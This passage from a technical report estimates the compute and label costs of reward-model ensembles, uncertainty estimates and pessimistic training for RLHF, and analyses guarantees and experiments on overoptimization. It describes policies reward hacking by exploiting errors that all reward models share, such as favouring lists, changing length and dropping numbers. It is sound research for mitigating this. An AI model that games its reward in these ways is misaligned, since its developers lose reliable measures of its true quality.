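Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the worst-case and variance rules reduced it but needed a KL penalty to stop it entirely. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance. One benefit of an ensemble is therefore that it can use a lighter KL penalty.

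Performance improved noticeably between three and four members and hardly at all between four and five. Most reasonable values of λ worked well.

These were small models with artificial labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and took a less favourable view of ensembles in general and of the worst-case rule, which they found worse than the alternatives overall. The differences between rules were small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. A developer with noisy labels has some reason to prefer the variance rule, but the choice of rule probably matters less than how much the ensemble members differ.

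An ensemble can also make results more predictable without raising the average. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models of 2 billion parameters in exactly the same way and found that they gave widely different rewards to the same response. They then used the variance to set the strength of the KL penalty for each response, so that the policy moved least where the models disagreed most. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with this method and 80 without it. Only 5 per cent of the copies trained with the method ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 29 per cent of the others, while the average reward did not differ significantly. The lower risk of a bad run justifies the cost of an ensemble for a team that can afford only one or two full training runs.

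### Labels, training and scoring

A developer could give each member its own share of the data, which would make the members more varied but worse. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the pairs because training on less data raises the error on new pairs. In the standard example, a five-way split would leave each member with 8,000 pairs, which lowers the ceiling on its gain in gold reward by about 7 per cent under the formula from Aouad and colleagues. A developer with only 5,000 pairs could give each member 1,000, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than chance even with more pairs than that. Buying a separate set of 40,000 pairs for each of the four extra members would cost $208,000 at $1.30 a pair. A small team can afford a human-labelled ensemble only if the members share the data.

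The compute for training follows from a standard rule of thumb. For each token, a network does about two operations per parameter to produce its output and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

One pass over the pairs covers 80 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that requires 3.84 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 2.7 GPU-hours on an H100 at the assumed speed. Each member costs about $5 per pass, and five members cost $27. Five passes, as in the original experiments, would bring the total to $133.

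Scoring takes only two operations per parameter for each token, but it covers more text than training. A million responses contain a billion tokens, so each member needs 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations to score them. That takes 11 GPU-hours and costs $22, or $111 for five members. Including one training pass, the ensemble costs $138, compared with $28 for a single reward model.

These costs cover only the final run. If a team used ten GPU-hours for development for every GPU-hour of the final run, as Morrison and colleagues found for Olmo 3, and used the full ensemble throughout, the extra cost would rise from $110 to about $1,200, still under 3 per cent of a small team's budget. For a reasoning model with 10,000-token responses, scoring with five ensemble members would cost about $1,100 per run, or more than $12,000 with the same allowance for development.

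Memory can be a bigger obstacle than cost. At two bytes per parameter, each member takes up 16 GB, so five fill the entire 80 GB of a standard H100 and leave no room for the input text. The policy and the reference model also need memory. A team can rent another GPU or load the members one at a time, which is slower and requires more engineering. Memory is less of a problem when training the members because the team can train them one after another.

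### The overhead in reinforcement learning

The cost of an ensemble looks different as a share of the whole reinforcement learning run. Let P be the number of parameters in the policy and R the number in each reward model. For every token in a response, the policy does about 2P operations to generate it and 6P to learn from it. The reference model does another 2P to supply the KL penalty. Each reward model adds 2R, so with k members

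operations per token = 10P + 2kR

If the reward models are as large as the policy, going from one to five raises the total from 12P to 20P, an increase of 67 per cent. In the standard example, the total rises from 67 GPU-hours to 111. If each reward model is a tenth of the policy's size, the same change raises the total from 10.2P to 11P, or 8 per cent. However, smaller reward models are less accurate, and Gao and colleagues found that they led to earlier and steeper overoptimization.

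The formula counts operations, but running time also depends on how fast they are carried out. Generation is slower than scoring, and if it ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, five full-size members would add 27 per cent to the running time instead of 67. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also train a second network to predict rewards. If that network were as large as the policy, it would add about 8P operations per token, which alone would lower the percentage increase from the ensemble to 40. Making several updates on each batch of responses would lower it further.

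The formula also leaves out memory, data transfer between GPUs and the time the policy is idle until the slowest reward model finishes. An ensemble therefore takes more GPU time than an estimate based on the operation count, especially on a small cluster where the extra models need GPUs that could otherwise generate responses.

### Cheaper versions

A run costs about $110, so a small team has little reason to economize on compute. The main reason to use a more efficient ensemble is to save memory, which matters more as the models get larger. Five reward models with 30 billion parameters each need 300 GB for their weights alone, which takes four H100s.

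The simplest way to save money is for the members to share one large network, the backbone, and differ only in the final layer, or head, that outputs the reward. In an 8-billion-parameter model a linear head has only a few thousand parameters, so extra heads add almost no compute or storage. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared one backbone with three heads to a full ensemble of three reward models, all with 1.3 billion parameters, and used the worst-case rule for both. The two designs reached similar gold rewards in reinforcement learning, but the shared model needed one pass over the data instead of three. In the standard example, training would cost $5 with a shared backbone and $48 with a full ensemble.

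The comparison may slightly favour the shared model. Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three members, saying that earlier work had found no benefit from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers more variety for a little more memory. The developer freezes the backbone and trains an adapter for each member, which is a small correction to the backbone's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices and, at a rank of 16, has about 131,000 parameters for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which itself has 16.8 million. Five adapters together add less than a gigabyte to the 16 GB backbone. Training takes about a third less compute because the frozen parameters need no updates. Scoring compute doesn't fall, because each adapter changes the calculation throughout the network, so every member needs its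 own full pass. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

A developer can also train several full reward models and average their parameters into one. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single reward model, although training five models still takes five times as much. *UMM-RM* credits this approach with better reliability on unfamiliar responses and proposes a related design that merges several expert components into one reward model. As Hahami and colleagues note, however, an averaged model gives only one reward, so there is no disagreement to measure. The developer therefore can't use the worst-case and variance rules.

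A developer can get an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model by training it to output a range. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict several quantiles of the reward, such as the values the true score should fall below 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. A wide gap between the outer quantiles marks a reward as unreliable. They tested this by keeping the half of the responses with the narrowest ranges and checking how well the model predicted human or AI ratings of them. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset, the predictions explained 79 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 63 per cent for a conventional ensemble.

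This method takes little compute but many labels. Pan and colleagues held back 20 per cent of their training data to calibrate the ranges. In the standard example, that would mean holding back 8,000 pairs, worth $10,400 at $1.30 each, to avoid spending about $110 on an ensemble. The method also learns from numerical ratings, so a team with only preference pairs would have to collect ratings or adapt the training. The published experiments cover predicting ratings, not reinforcement learning, so they don't yet show that the ranges prevent overoptimization.

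The broadest comparison of these designs is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich. It covers ensembles of 20 heads, ensembles of eight LoRA adapters, a method that randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained model, and a Bayesian head. The Bayesian head uses the embedding z, the list of numbers that the backbone produces for a response. With z⁺ and z⁻ for the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, the uncertainty is

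u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

Here λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty is high when z points in a direction along which the training pairs hardly differed, because the model learned little about that direction. Computing the uncertainty takes one pass through the backbone and one extra matrix, which is about 67 MB for embeddings of 4,096 numbers.

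*RewardUQ* scored each method on how often it was confidently right and how rarely it was confidently wrong. The Bayesian head led in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when that backbone was already a tuned reward model (public ones are available) than when it was a general language model. *RewardUQ* tested the heads on models of up to 32 billion parameters but limited the LoRA and switching-off methods to 4 billion because of the compute they required, even with four GH200 GPUs and 378 GB of memory in total. It did not run reinforcement learning, so a method's ranking may not match its value in training.

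The result suggests a very cheap design for a small team. Running the responses (80 million tokens) once through a frozen, tuned reward model and storing their embeddings would take 0.9 GPU-hours, or about $2. Training 20 heads on the stored embeddings would add very little to that cost.

| Design, with five members where relevant | Training, one pass | Scoring a million responses | Memory for weights | Main drawback |
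|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | $5 | $22 | 16 GB | No measure of disagreement |
| Full ensemble | $27 | $111 | 80 GB | Memory |
| LoRA adapters | $18 | $111 | Under 17 GB | Scoring as costly as the full ensemble |
| Trained backbone, several heads | $5 | $22 | 16 GB | Members share nearly everything |
| Frozen backbone, several heads | $2 | $22 | 16 GB | Needs a tuned reward model to start from |
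| Averaged weights | $27 | $22 | 16 GB | No measure of disagreement |
| Quantile outputs | $5 | $22 | 16 GB | Holds back a fifth of the labels |

### Errors that every member shares

All of these designs depend on members making different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how far that is true by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles built from different pretrained models with ensembles built from the same one.

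On held-out pairs for the two preference tasks, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Their ratings diverged once optimization pushed responses away from the training data. Two reward models from different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reward models from the same pretrained model were more likely to overrate the same responses. Pretraining seems to determine much of what a reward model responds to, and fine-tuning with a new seed changes comparatively little.

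On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, the summaries selected by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble of reward models built from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3 per cent, and an ensemble built from five different pretrained models raised it to 90 per cent. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models, still frequent with ensembles built from one pretrained model, and rare with ensembles built from five.

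Even the most varied ensembles do not prevent every failure. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from 8 per cent in the preference data to about 50 per cent, and every member scored these answers highly. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and omitted numbers when it was for factual accuracy, which leaves less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy produces outputs far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Their scores therefore differ little, so neither the worst-case rule nor a variance penalty helps.

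Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a number on the loss. If ρ is the average correlation between the members' errors, averaging k of them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent members would. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones. Ten are worth 1.8, and no number of members can be worth more than two. Halving the correlation to 0.25 makes five members worth 2.5. A developer with a correlated ensemble should therefore spend on variety before adding members, which fits the small benefit that Coste and colleagues found from a fifth.

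The same analysis gives an upper limit on how much the best of n responses is overrated, proportional to the square root of the error variance times log n. Averaging five members with independent errors would lower that limit by 55 per cent, or by 23 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also supports averaging, with a proof that if a reward is close enough to the true one, a policy's gains on it carry over to the true reward. But averaging can only remove errors that differ between members. Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error common to all members cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every member adds a point for lists, the rewards are the same as they would be if lists really were a point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements.

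Pretraining each backbone separately is the most direct way to get variety, but it costs far more than an ordinary ensemble. By the training formula, pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 33,000 GPU-hours, or $67,000. Four extra backbones would cost $267,000, and many current models are trained on several times as much text. A mid-size developer could do this, but it would take a sizeable part of its budget. A small team could perhaps pretrain five 2-billion-parameter models for about $25,000 at the price reported for *Puro-2B*, but that would take half its money and the reward models would be weak.

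Fine-tuning open-weight models from different developers is much cheaper because the developers have already paid for the pretraining. Training and scoring still cost the same as for any other full ensemble of that size. Using different model families does not always prevent overoptimization, however. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested evaluators from four families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). Each judged whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability of a "yes". The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

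The ensemble in that test was at a disadvantage because its evaluators had not been trained on preference data, one of them was the policy itself, and the reward was a plain mean. Trained reward models combined with a worst-case rule might have resisted exploitation for longer. But the test shows that different model families can share weaknesses that a policy learns to exploit, so an ensemble drawn from them still needs an outside check.

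### Choosing which pairs to label

An ensemble costs so little compared with human labels that it would easily pay for itself if it reduced the number of labels needed. A developer could label an initial batch of response pairs, train the ensemble on it, and use the ensemble to score a large pool of unlabelled pairs. The developer would then buy labels only for the pairs on which the members disagree most about which response is better, retrain, and repeat.

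The evidence that this works for language models is weak. *RewardUQ* lists many studies that use the method and describes lower annotation costs as a promise of the approach, but does not measure a saving. The closest study to this use of reward models is a 2022 one by Gleave and Irving, cited by Afrin and Shihab. It found that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they came from the same pretrained model.

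Ensemble members may disagree about a pair because the two responses are nearly equal, in which case annotators will probably disagree too and the label will carry little information. Selecting pairs by disagreement also misses the errors that all members share, where human labels are most needed. The large saving in *RLTHF* came from a different selection method, which found pairs that an AI labeller had probably got wrong.

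A developer should therefore budget for the full number of labels and not count on a saving. The experiment is still cheap. With 200,000 candidate pairs in the standard example, five members would take 22 GPU-hours ($44) to score the pool, and retraining them on 40,000 pairs would cost $27. A round would cost $71, excluding the cost of generating the responses. At $1.30 per human label, it would break even by saving 55 labels. At 2.6 cents for a careful AI label, it would have to save about 2,700, or 7 per cent of the 40,000. With a single AI vote per pair, labelling the entire pool would cost only $160, so there is little to save.

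## Budgeting for pessimistic training

An ensemble can show which rewards are uncertain, and pessimistic training lowers those rewards. The practical versions cost a small team very little, adding between almost nothing and about $110 of compute in the standard example. Labels are the bigger problem. Pessimism steers the policy towards good responses that the preference data cover, so it can't make up for data that cover few of them.

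### Choosing by the lower bound

Suppose a reward model scores three responses to one prompt. Responses A and B resemble many in the preference data, and C resembles almost none.

| Response | Estimated reward | Error bar | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | ±0.3 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.5 | ±0.2 | 1.3 |
| C | 3.0 | ±2.0 | 1.0 |

A policy trained on the estimates learns to write C, whose true reward could be anywhere from 1 to 5. A pessimistic developer trains on the lower confidence bound (the estimate minus the error bar), so the policy learns to write A. The error bars can come from disagreement within an ensemble or from one of the measures described below.

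A short argument shows why this works. Suppose every true reward lies within its error bar. The chosen response is then worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the best response. That in turn lies no more than two error bars below the best response's true reward. So

shortfall ≤ 2 × (error bar of the best response)

Without pessimism, the shortfall also depends on the error bar of whichever response the policy chooses. One badly overrated response can ruin the result, even if the data cover the best response well. Responses are easily overrated because if a response wins its only comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit pushes its reward as high as the model allows.

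Pessimism has a price too. If C really is worth 5 and A is worth 2, the cautious choice loses three points.

### The guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned this argument into a guarantee for preference data. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, such as the embedding from a frozen language model. In their method the error bar is proportional to

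√(d/n) · √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v))

where n is the number of pairs, φ holds the average features of the policy's responses, and v is a reference point, for which they suggest the most common features in the data. Σ is the average of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the training pairs. Apart from scaling and the reference point, this is the Bayesian-head uncertainty from *RewardUQ*, which grows as responses depart from what the training pairs compared.

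Let C be the square of the second factor, calculated for the best policy. This is the coverage coefficient, and a low value means good coverage. The guarantee then takes the form

shortfall ≤ constant × √(C · d / n)

Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. They constructed a problem with only four possible responses in which a policy that follows the plain estimate falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n.

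The guarantee also holds against any other policy, with C calculated for that policy. Pessimistic training should therefore do about as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, proved a version that doesn't require a weighted sum of fixed features. In place of d, it uses the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different reward models the developer could have fitted. Coverage matters more in this version, because the shortfall grows with C/√n instead of √(C/n). (Their own coefficient is the square root of C, so the number of pairs grows with its fourth power.)

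Much of that difference comes from how they set the strength of the pessimism, η. Apart from the KL term, their proof bounds the shortfall by aCη + b/(ηn), where a and b don't depend on coverage. They set η in proportion to 1/√n, regardless of C. A developer who knew C could set η in proportion to 1/√(Cn) and recover the √(C/n) rate. Nobody knows C in advance, which is one theoretical reason to tune η by experiment.

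### From the guarantee to a label budget

Rearranging the formula shows that the number of pairs needed is proportional to C and inversely proportional to the square of the shortfall. The table applies this to the standard example, with human labels at $1.30 each and careful AI labels at 2.6 cents.

| Goal | Pairs | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40,000 | $52,000 | $1,040 |
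| Half the shortfall | 160,000 | $208,000 | $4,160 |
| Same shortfall with coverage 100 times worse | 4 million | $5.2 million | $104,000 |
| The same, with the bound from Liu, Lu and colleagues | 400 million | $520 million | $10.4 million |

These figures are useful only for comparing budgets. A developer can't use the guarantee to work out how many pairs are enough, as a rough calculation shows. For a linear head on 4,096 features, with 40,000 pairs and rewards between −4 and 4, √(d/n) is 0.32. The full bound in Zhu and colleagues multiplies this by about 57, because a comparison between responses with very different rewards carries little information. Even with C and the unspecified constant both set to 1, the bound allows a shortfall of 18 points, although the largest possible is 8. Lowering the bound to one point would take 13 million pairs.

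Rankings may stretch the budget further. At the reading speed and wage used earlier, an annotator can read four 1,000-token responses for about $3 and put them in order, which yields six pairwise comparisons, while six separate pairs would cost $9. The comparisons from a ranking share responses, so they carry less information than six independent pairs would. InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into pairs for training, and Zhu and colleagues showed that fitting each ranking as a whole gives more precise estimates when the dataset is large.

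### Why bad coverage calls for fresh labels

Another way to measure coverage is to divide a response's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the process that produced the data. C is at most the largest such ratio. For best-of-n sampling, the ratio never exceeds n, so if the starting model wrote the responses in the preference data, C is at most 16 for best-of-16.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much more probable a response can become. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes compound. If a policy makes each of 1,000 tokens about 2.5 per cent more probable, the whole response becomes exp(25), or 72 billion, times more probable. Real training runs have produced higher ratios. Multiplying the standard example's 40,000 pairs by 72 billion brings the cost to $2.3 trillion, even with a single AI vote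 per pair.

The ratio version of the guarantee is therefore useless for setting a budget. The feature version may be more useful, because a policy can change its wording enough to produce enormous ratios while its responses keep roughly the same features, and the reward model may still judge those responses accurately. To check this, a developer can compute the feature-based coefficient for the current policy from embeddings of the 40,000 training pairs, which cost about $2, and of 10,000 of the policy's latest responses, which cost about 20 cents.

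If the coefficient has risen sharply, it makes sense to label the current policy's outputs. The developer could divide the 40,000 pairs into four batches of 10,000, collecting the first from the starting model and each later batch from the current policy, so that every round begins with a probability ratio of about one. The labels would cost the same, but retraining the reward model each round on all the pairs so far would raise that part of the compute cost from $5 to $13. The main drawbacks are delay and organization, since annotators must be available when the policy is ready.

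Going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen under the logarithmic formula from Gao and colleagues, so buying 40,000 labels over a few rounds looks better than buying them all at once.

### Pessimism through an added supervised loss

The method that needs the least data and compute is a change to the DPO training loss. DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, but it doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes. Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only training data is one comparison, in which *a* beat *b*. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the policy never writes *b*. A policy that splits its output evenly between *a* and *c* therefore minimizes the loss, even though *c* is the worst response.

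Their remedy is to train on

DPO loss − w · log(probability of the preferred response)

where w is a small weight. The second term is the ordinary supervised loss from fine-tuning on examples. In the illustration, it moves all the probability to a.

This is pessimistic because the developer trains against an imagined opponent, who picks a reward model that fits the labels well but gives the policy a low reward compared with some baseline. The developer wants the policy that does best against that choice. Under certain conditions on the set of reward models, the two can choose in the opposite order without changing the outcome. For a fixed reward model, the best policy has the same formula that DPO uses. Substituting that formula into the objective gives the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on the baseline's responses, and the developer can use the preferred responses as the baseline.

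DPO already computes the probability of each preferred response, so the extra term adds almost no compute and requires no new labels. A run with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 60,000 prompts took three hours on eight A100 GPUs, which costs $48 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The measured benefit is small. GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to plain DPO's in 56 per cent of 150 comparisons for one series of models and 54 per cent for another. With 150 comparisons, the standard error is about four percentage points, so either result could be chance. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. The preferred responses also stayed more probable during training, but the added loss trains for that directly, so this is weak evidence of less overoptimization. The method is worth trying because it requires so few extra resources,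 but it can only imitate the responses in the dataset, and a preferred response may just be the better of two poor ones.

### Confidence sets

The method closest to the theory also takes the most compute. The developer defines a confidence set of all the reward models that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one, then scores each policy by the least favourable model in the set. If the features are fixed, the formula given earlier provides this score and needs only one extra matrix, but with a full neural network the developer must repeat the search for the least favourable model whenever the policy changes.

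If reinforcement learning in the standard example makes 1,000 updates, and the search at each update takes one $5 training pass over the pairs, the searches cost more than $5,000. A team that needed ten trial runs would use up its whole budget. One pass might also be too few to find the least favourable model. Liu, Lu and colleagues call such methods intractable, and Zhu and colleagues concede that theirs may not be directly usable with neural networks. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of five reward models is a crude substitute, because it searches only those five.

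### Caution

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a method that needs prompts but no labels. In reinforcement learning, a technique called curiosity gives a system extra reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. The paper's method, "caution", reverses this by lowering the reward when predictions are bad.

The developer freezes the reward model and trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's activations at one layer on ordinary responses sampled from the policy. The predictor becomes accurate on typical responses but stays inaccurate on unusual ones, so its squared error can serve as an error bar on the reward. Best-of-n then selects the response with the highest reward minus a multiple of that error.

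Yu and colleagues used at most 5,000 training examples and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. In the standard example, even a predictor as large as the reward model would cost about $2 to train on 5,000 responses for five passes, and $22 to run on a million responses. Smaller predictors worked at least as well in their tests, because the more powerful ones also learned to reproduce the activations for unusual responses.

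The experiments used a policy with 3 billion parameters and three sets of questions with checkable answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The predictor learned only from GSM8K prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
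| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

A careful developer would gain less than the almost ten points seen on GSM8K. With the reward alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent at a smaller n, so a developer who stopped there would be less than two points behind and would have generated far fewer responses. But finding the peak requires some checked answers.

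Part of the gain may also come from formatting. GSM8K answers had to follow a set format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out responses that don't. On the two harder sets, the best rule did not use the reward model. The reward model evidently hurt results there, and the penalty could only partly offset the harm.

Checkable answers let experimenters measure true quality without relying on another fallible reward model. The results are good evidence that the penalty can stop best-of-n from getting worse as n grows, but much weaker evidence about safety. The penalty favours typical responses, which works when the policy's typical answer is often correct. If the policy typically flatters the user, a frank reply is unusual and would lose points. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety tasks but did not test it on any. They also did not test reinforcement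 learning, where a policy could learn to write responses that earn a high reward and a low penalty.

### Can a developer do without pessimism?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that the lower bound is unnecessary. They fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, use its estimates without adjustment, and compute the best policy under the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. Under their guarantee, halving the shortfall takes twice as many pairs, compared with four times as many under the earlier one.

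This is possible because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty coefficient is β, no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable as it was under the starting model. The method drops the error bars, but the penalty provides similar protection. Zhu and colleagues had already described such penalties as a way to introduce pessimism. However, the new guarantee concerns reward after the KL penalty, so it doesn't promise the highest reward.

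The guarantee becomes very expensive when the penalty is weak. The number of pairs it requires is proportional to

(1/β) · exp(2/β)

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that number by about 660 million. At β = 0.04, the probability ratio can be as large as exp(25), the same limit that made the coverage guarantee useless.

Wu and colleagues also analysed a version that collects labels during training. In each round, an annotator compares a response from the current policy with one from the starting model, and the developer refits the reward model. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only with log T, and no existing dataset has to cover the policy, although a factor of exp(1/β) remains. This result supports buying fresh labels in batches.

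Their experiments were small simulations with six possible responses and five features. They set β to 1, where the exponential factors are mild, and compared the greedy method with optimistic methods that seek out uncertain responses. The results were similar, though the greedy method had a slightly larger total shortfall. None of the simulations involved a language model or a pessimistic method trained on a fixed dataset.

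A team with on-policy pairs and a strong KL penalty may therefore gain little from adding pessimism. But a strong penalty can hold back real improvement, as it did with the single reward models that Coste and colleagues tested. The case for pessimism is that it targets uncertain responses, while a KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting model.

### Evidence that conservative training can backfire

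Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training made later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three strengths of its built-in KL constraint, β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further with reinforcement learning against an ensemble of three small reward models, and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage by adding up the amount by which proxy reward exceeded accuracy, each relative to its starting value. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the weakest constraint to the strongest.

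Three conditions are too few to establish a trend. Three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six, so the perfect ranking can't support the reported p < 0.05. Changing β also changed the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage, which was proportional to β, so the damage could have come from either stage.

The measure looks unstable. It counts only the periods when the proxy was ahead, and the proxy was behind for most of training. In the least conservative run, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting reward that can be close to zero.

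The proposed explanation doesn't fit the data well either. According to this explanation, a stronger constraint makes responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. But variety was almost the same in all three versions, and the most conservative version's responses were closest to the training data. The mathematical argument also implies that a stronger constraint increases variety, which contradicts the explanation.

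The experiment does not establish whether conservative DPO makes later reinforcement learning more dangerous, and it gives little reason to weaken the constraint. It suggests that in two-stage training, a model that stayed close to its starting point in the first stage still needs monitoring in the second.

### Tuning the penalty and what it costs

When the penalty is too weak, the policy shows the usual signs of overoptimization, and the uncertainty of its responses climbs well above that of the training pairs. The policy hardly changes if the penalty is too strong. Its divergence from the starting model stays close to zero, judges prefer its responses to the original ones only about half the time, and the trusted score stays flat even though weaker penalties improve it.

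Best-of-n is the cheapest method to start with, because the developer can score each response once, store the reward and the uncertainty, and combine them with different weights afterwards. With 500 prompts and 64 responses each, a five-member ensemble would cost less than $4 to run. Judging costs more, because comparing the selected responses with the starting model's at six settings takes up to 3,000 labels. Those labels cost $3,900 from people or $78 from a careful AI judge.

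In reinforcement learning, every setting needs its own run. If generation is ten times slower than the assumed speed, a run of the standard example with a five-member ensemble takes about 211 GPU-hours, or $420. Five settings would cost $2,100, and running each with three random seeds would cost $6,300, about an eighth of a small team's budget. Having people judge 500 responses from each setting would add $3,250. Tuning the added supervised loss is much cheaper, at about $240 for five runs of the size Liu, Lu and colleagues reported.

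A coarse search over the weight on caution is probably enough. Yu and colleagues varied it from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only), and GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 was 76.0 per cent at a weight of 0.4, 80.2 at 0.6 and 81.0 at 0.8. A small team could use best-of-n to narrow the range, then run reinforcement learning at two or three settings. It could start with the higher weights, because reinforcement learning usually moves the policy further than best-of-n does.

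The choice of tuning prompts matters more than testing many closely spaced weights. On GSM8K, the best results came from giving the reward some weight, but on both harder benchmarks they came from giving it none. A pessimism weight chosen on easy prompts could be much too weak for difficult or unusual prompts, where the reward model is least reliable, so the tuning set should include many of these harder prompts.

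## Deciding how many labels to hold back for validation

Developers need labels held out of training to tune a pessimism penalty, choose a reward model and decide when to stop training. They use these labels to measure a reward model's accuracy, notice overoptimization while the policy trains, and show that a serious failure is rare. Measuring accuracy takes about 800 labelled pairs, and each check for overoptimization takes a few hundred new judgements, so a small team can pay people for both. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 responses takes about 30,000 judged responses, which would cost $19,500 in human labour.

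### Measuring a reward model's accuracy

*RewardUQ* defines accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher reward. If the true accuracy is p, the number of pairs needed for a 95 per cent margin of error m is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Measuring an accuracy of 75 per cent to within 3 points takes about 800 labelled pairs, which cost $1,040 at $1.30 each or $21 with careful AI labels. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 7,200 pairs, which cost $9,360 or $187.

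Developers usually want to know which of two reward models is better, so they should test both on the same pairs. If on 20 per cent of the pairs exactly one model is right, measuring the difference in their accuracy to within 3 points takes about 850 pairs. Using a separate set for each model would take 1,600 pairs per model.

Noisy labels make a reward model look less accurate than it is. If annotators err at random at rate e, a model with true accuracy a agrees with the labels at a rate of e + a(1 − 2e). At 25 per cent noise, a perfect reward model would score 75 per cent, and one with a true accuracy of 75 per cent would score 62.5 per cent. The developer can estimate e from pairs that two people labelled and use it to convert the score back to true accuracy, but at this noise level the conversion doubles the margin of error. Getting the true accuracy to within 3 points would take about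 4,000 pairs, or $5,200.

### What training loses

Pairs held back for validation can't be used to train the reward model. Based on the learning curve from Aouad and colleagues, with the same simplifications as before, holding back 800 of the 40,000 pairs in the standard example lowers the maximum gain in gold reward by about 0.1 per cent. Holding back 7,200 lowers it by 0.9 per cent, and holding back half lowers it by 3 per cent.

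The curve measures reward after optimization, so the loss in held-out accuracy could be different. Even so, for a dataset of this size, the expense of holding labels back is mostly the price of the labels. Holding labels back does more harm when the dataset is small. A developer with 2,500 pairs who holds back 800 has 1,700 left for training, which is below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found.

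A developer can recover the loss by making every choice with the held-out set and then retraining on all the pairs, but this leaves no unused labels to test the final model.

### How repeated checks wear out a held-out set

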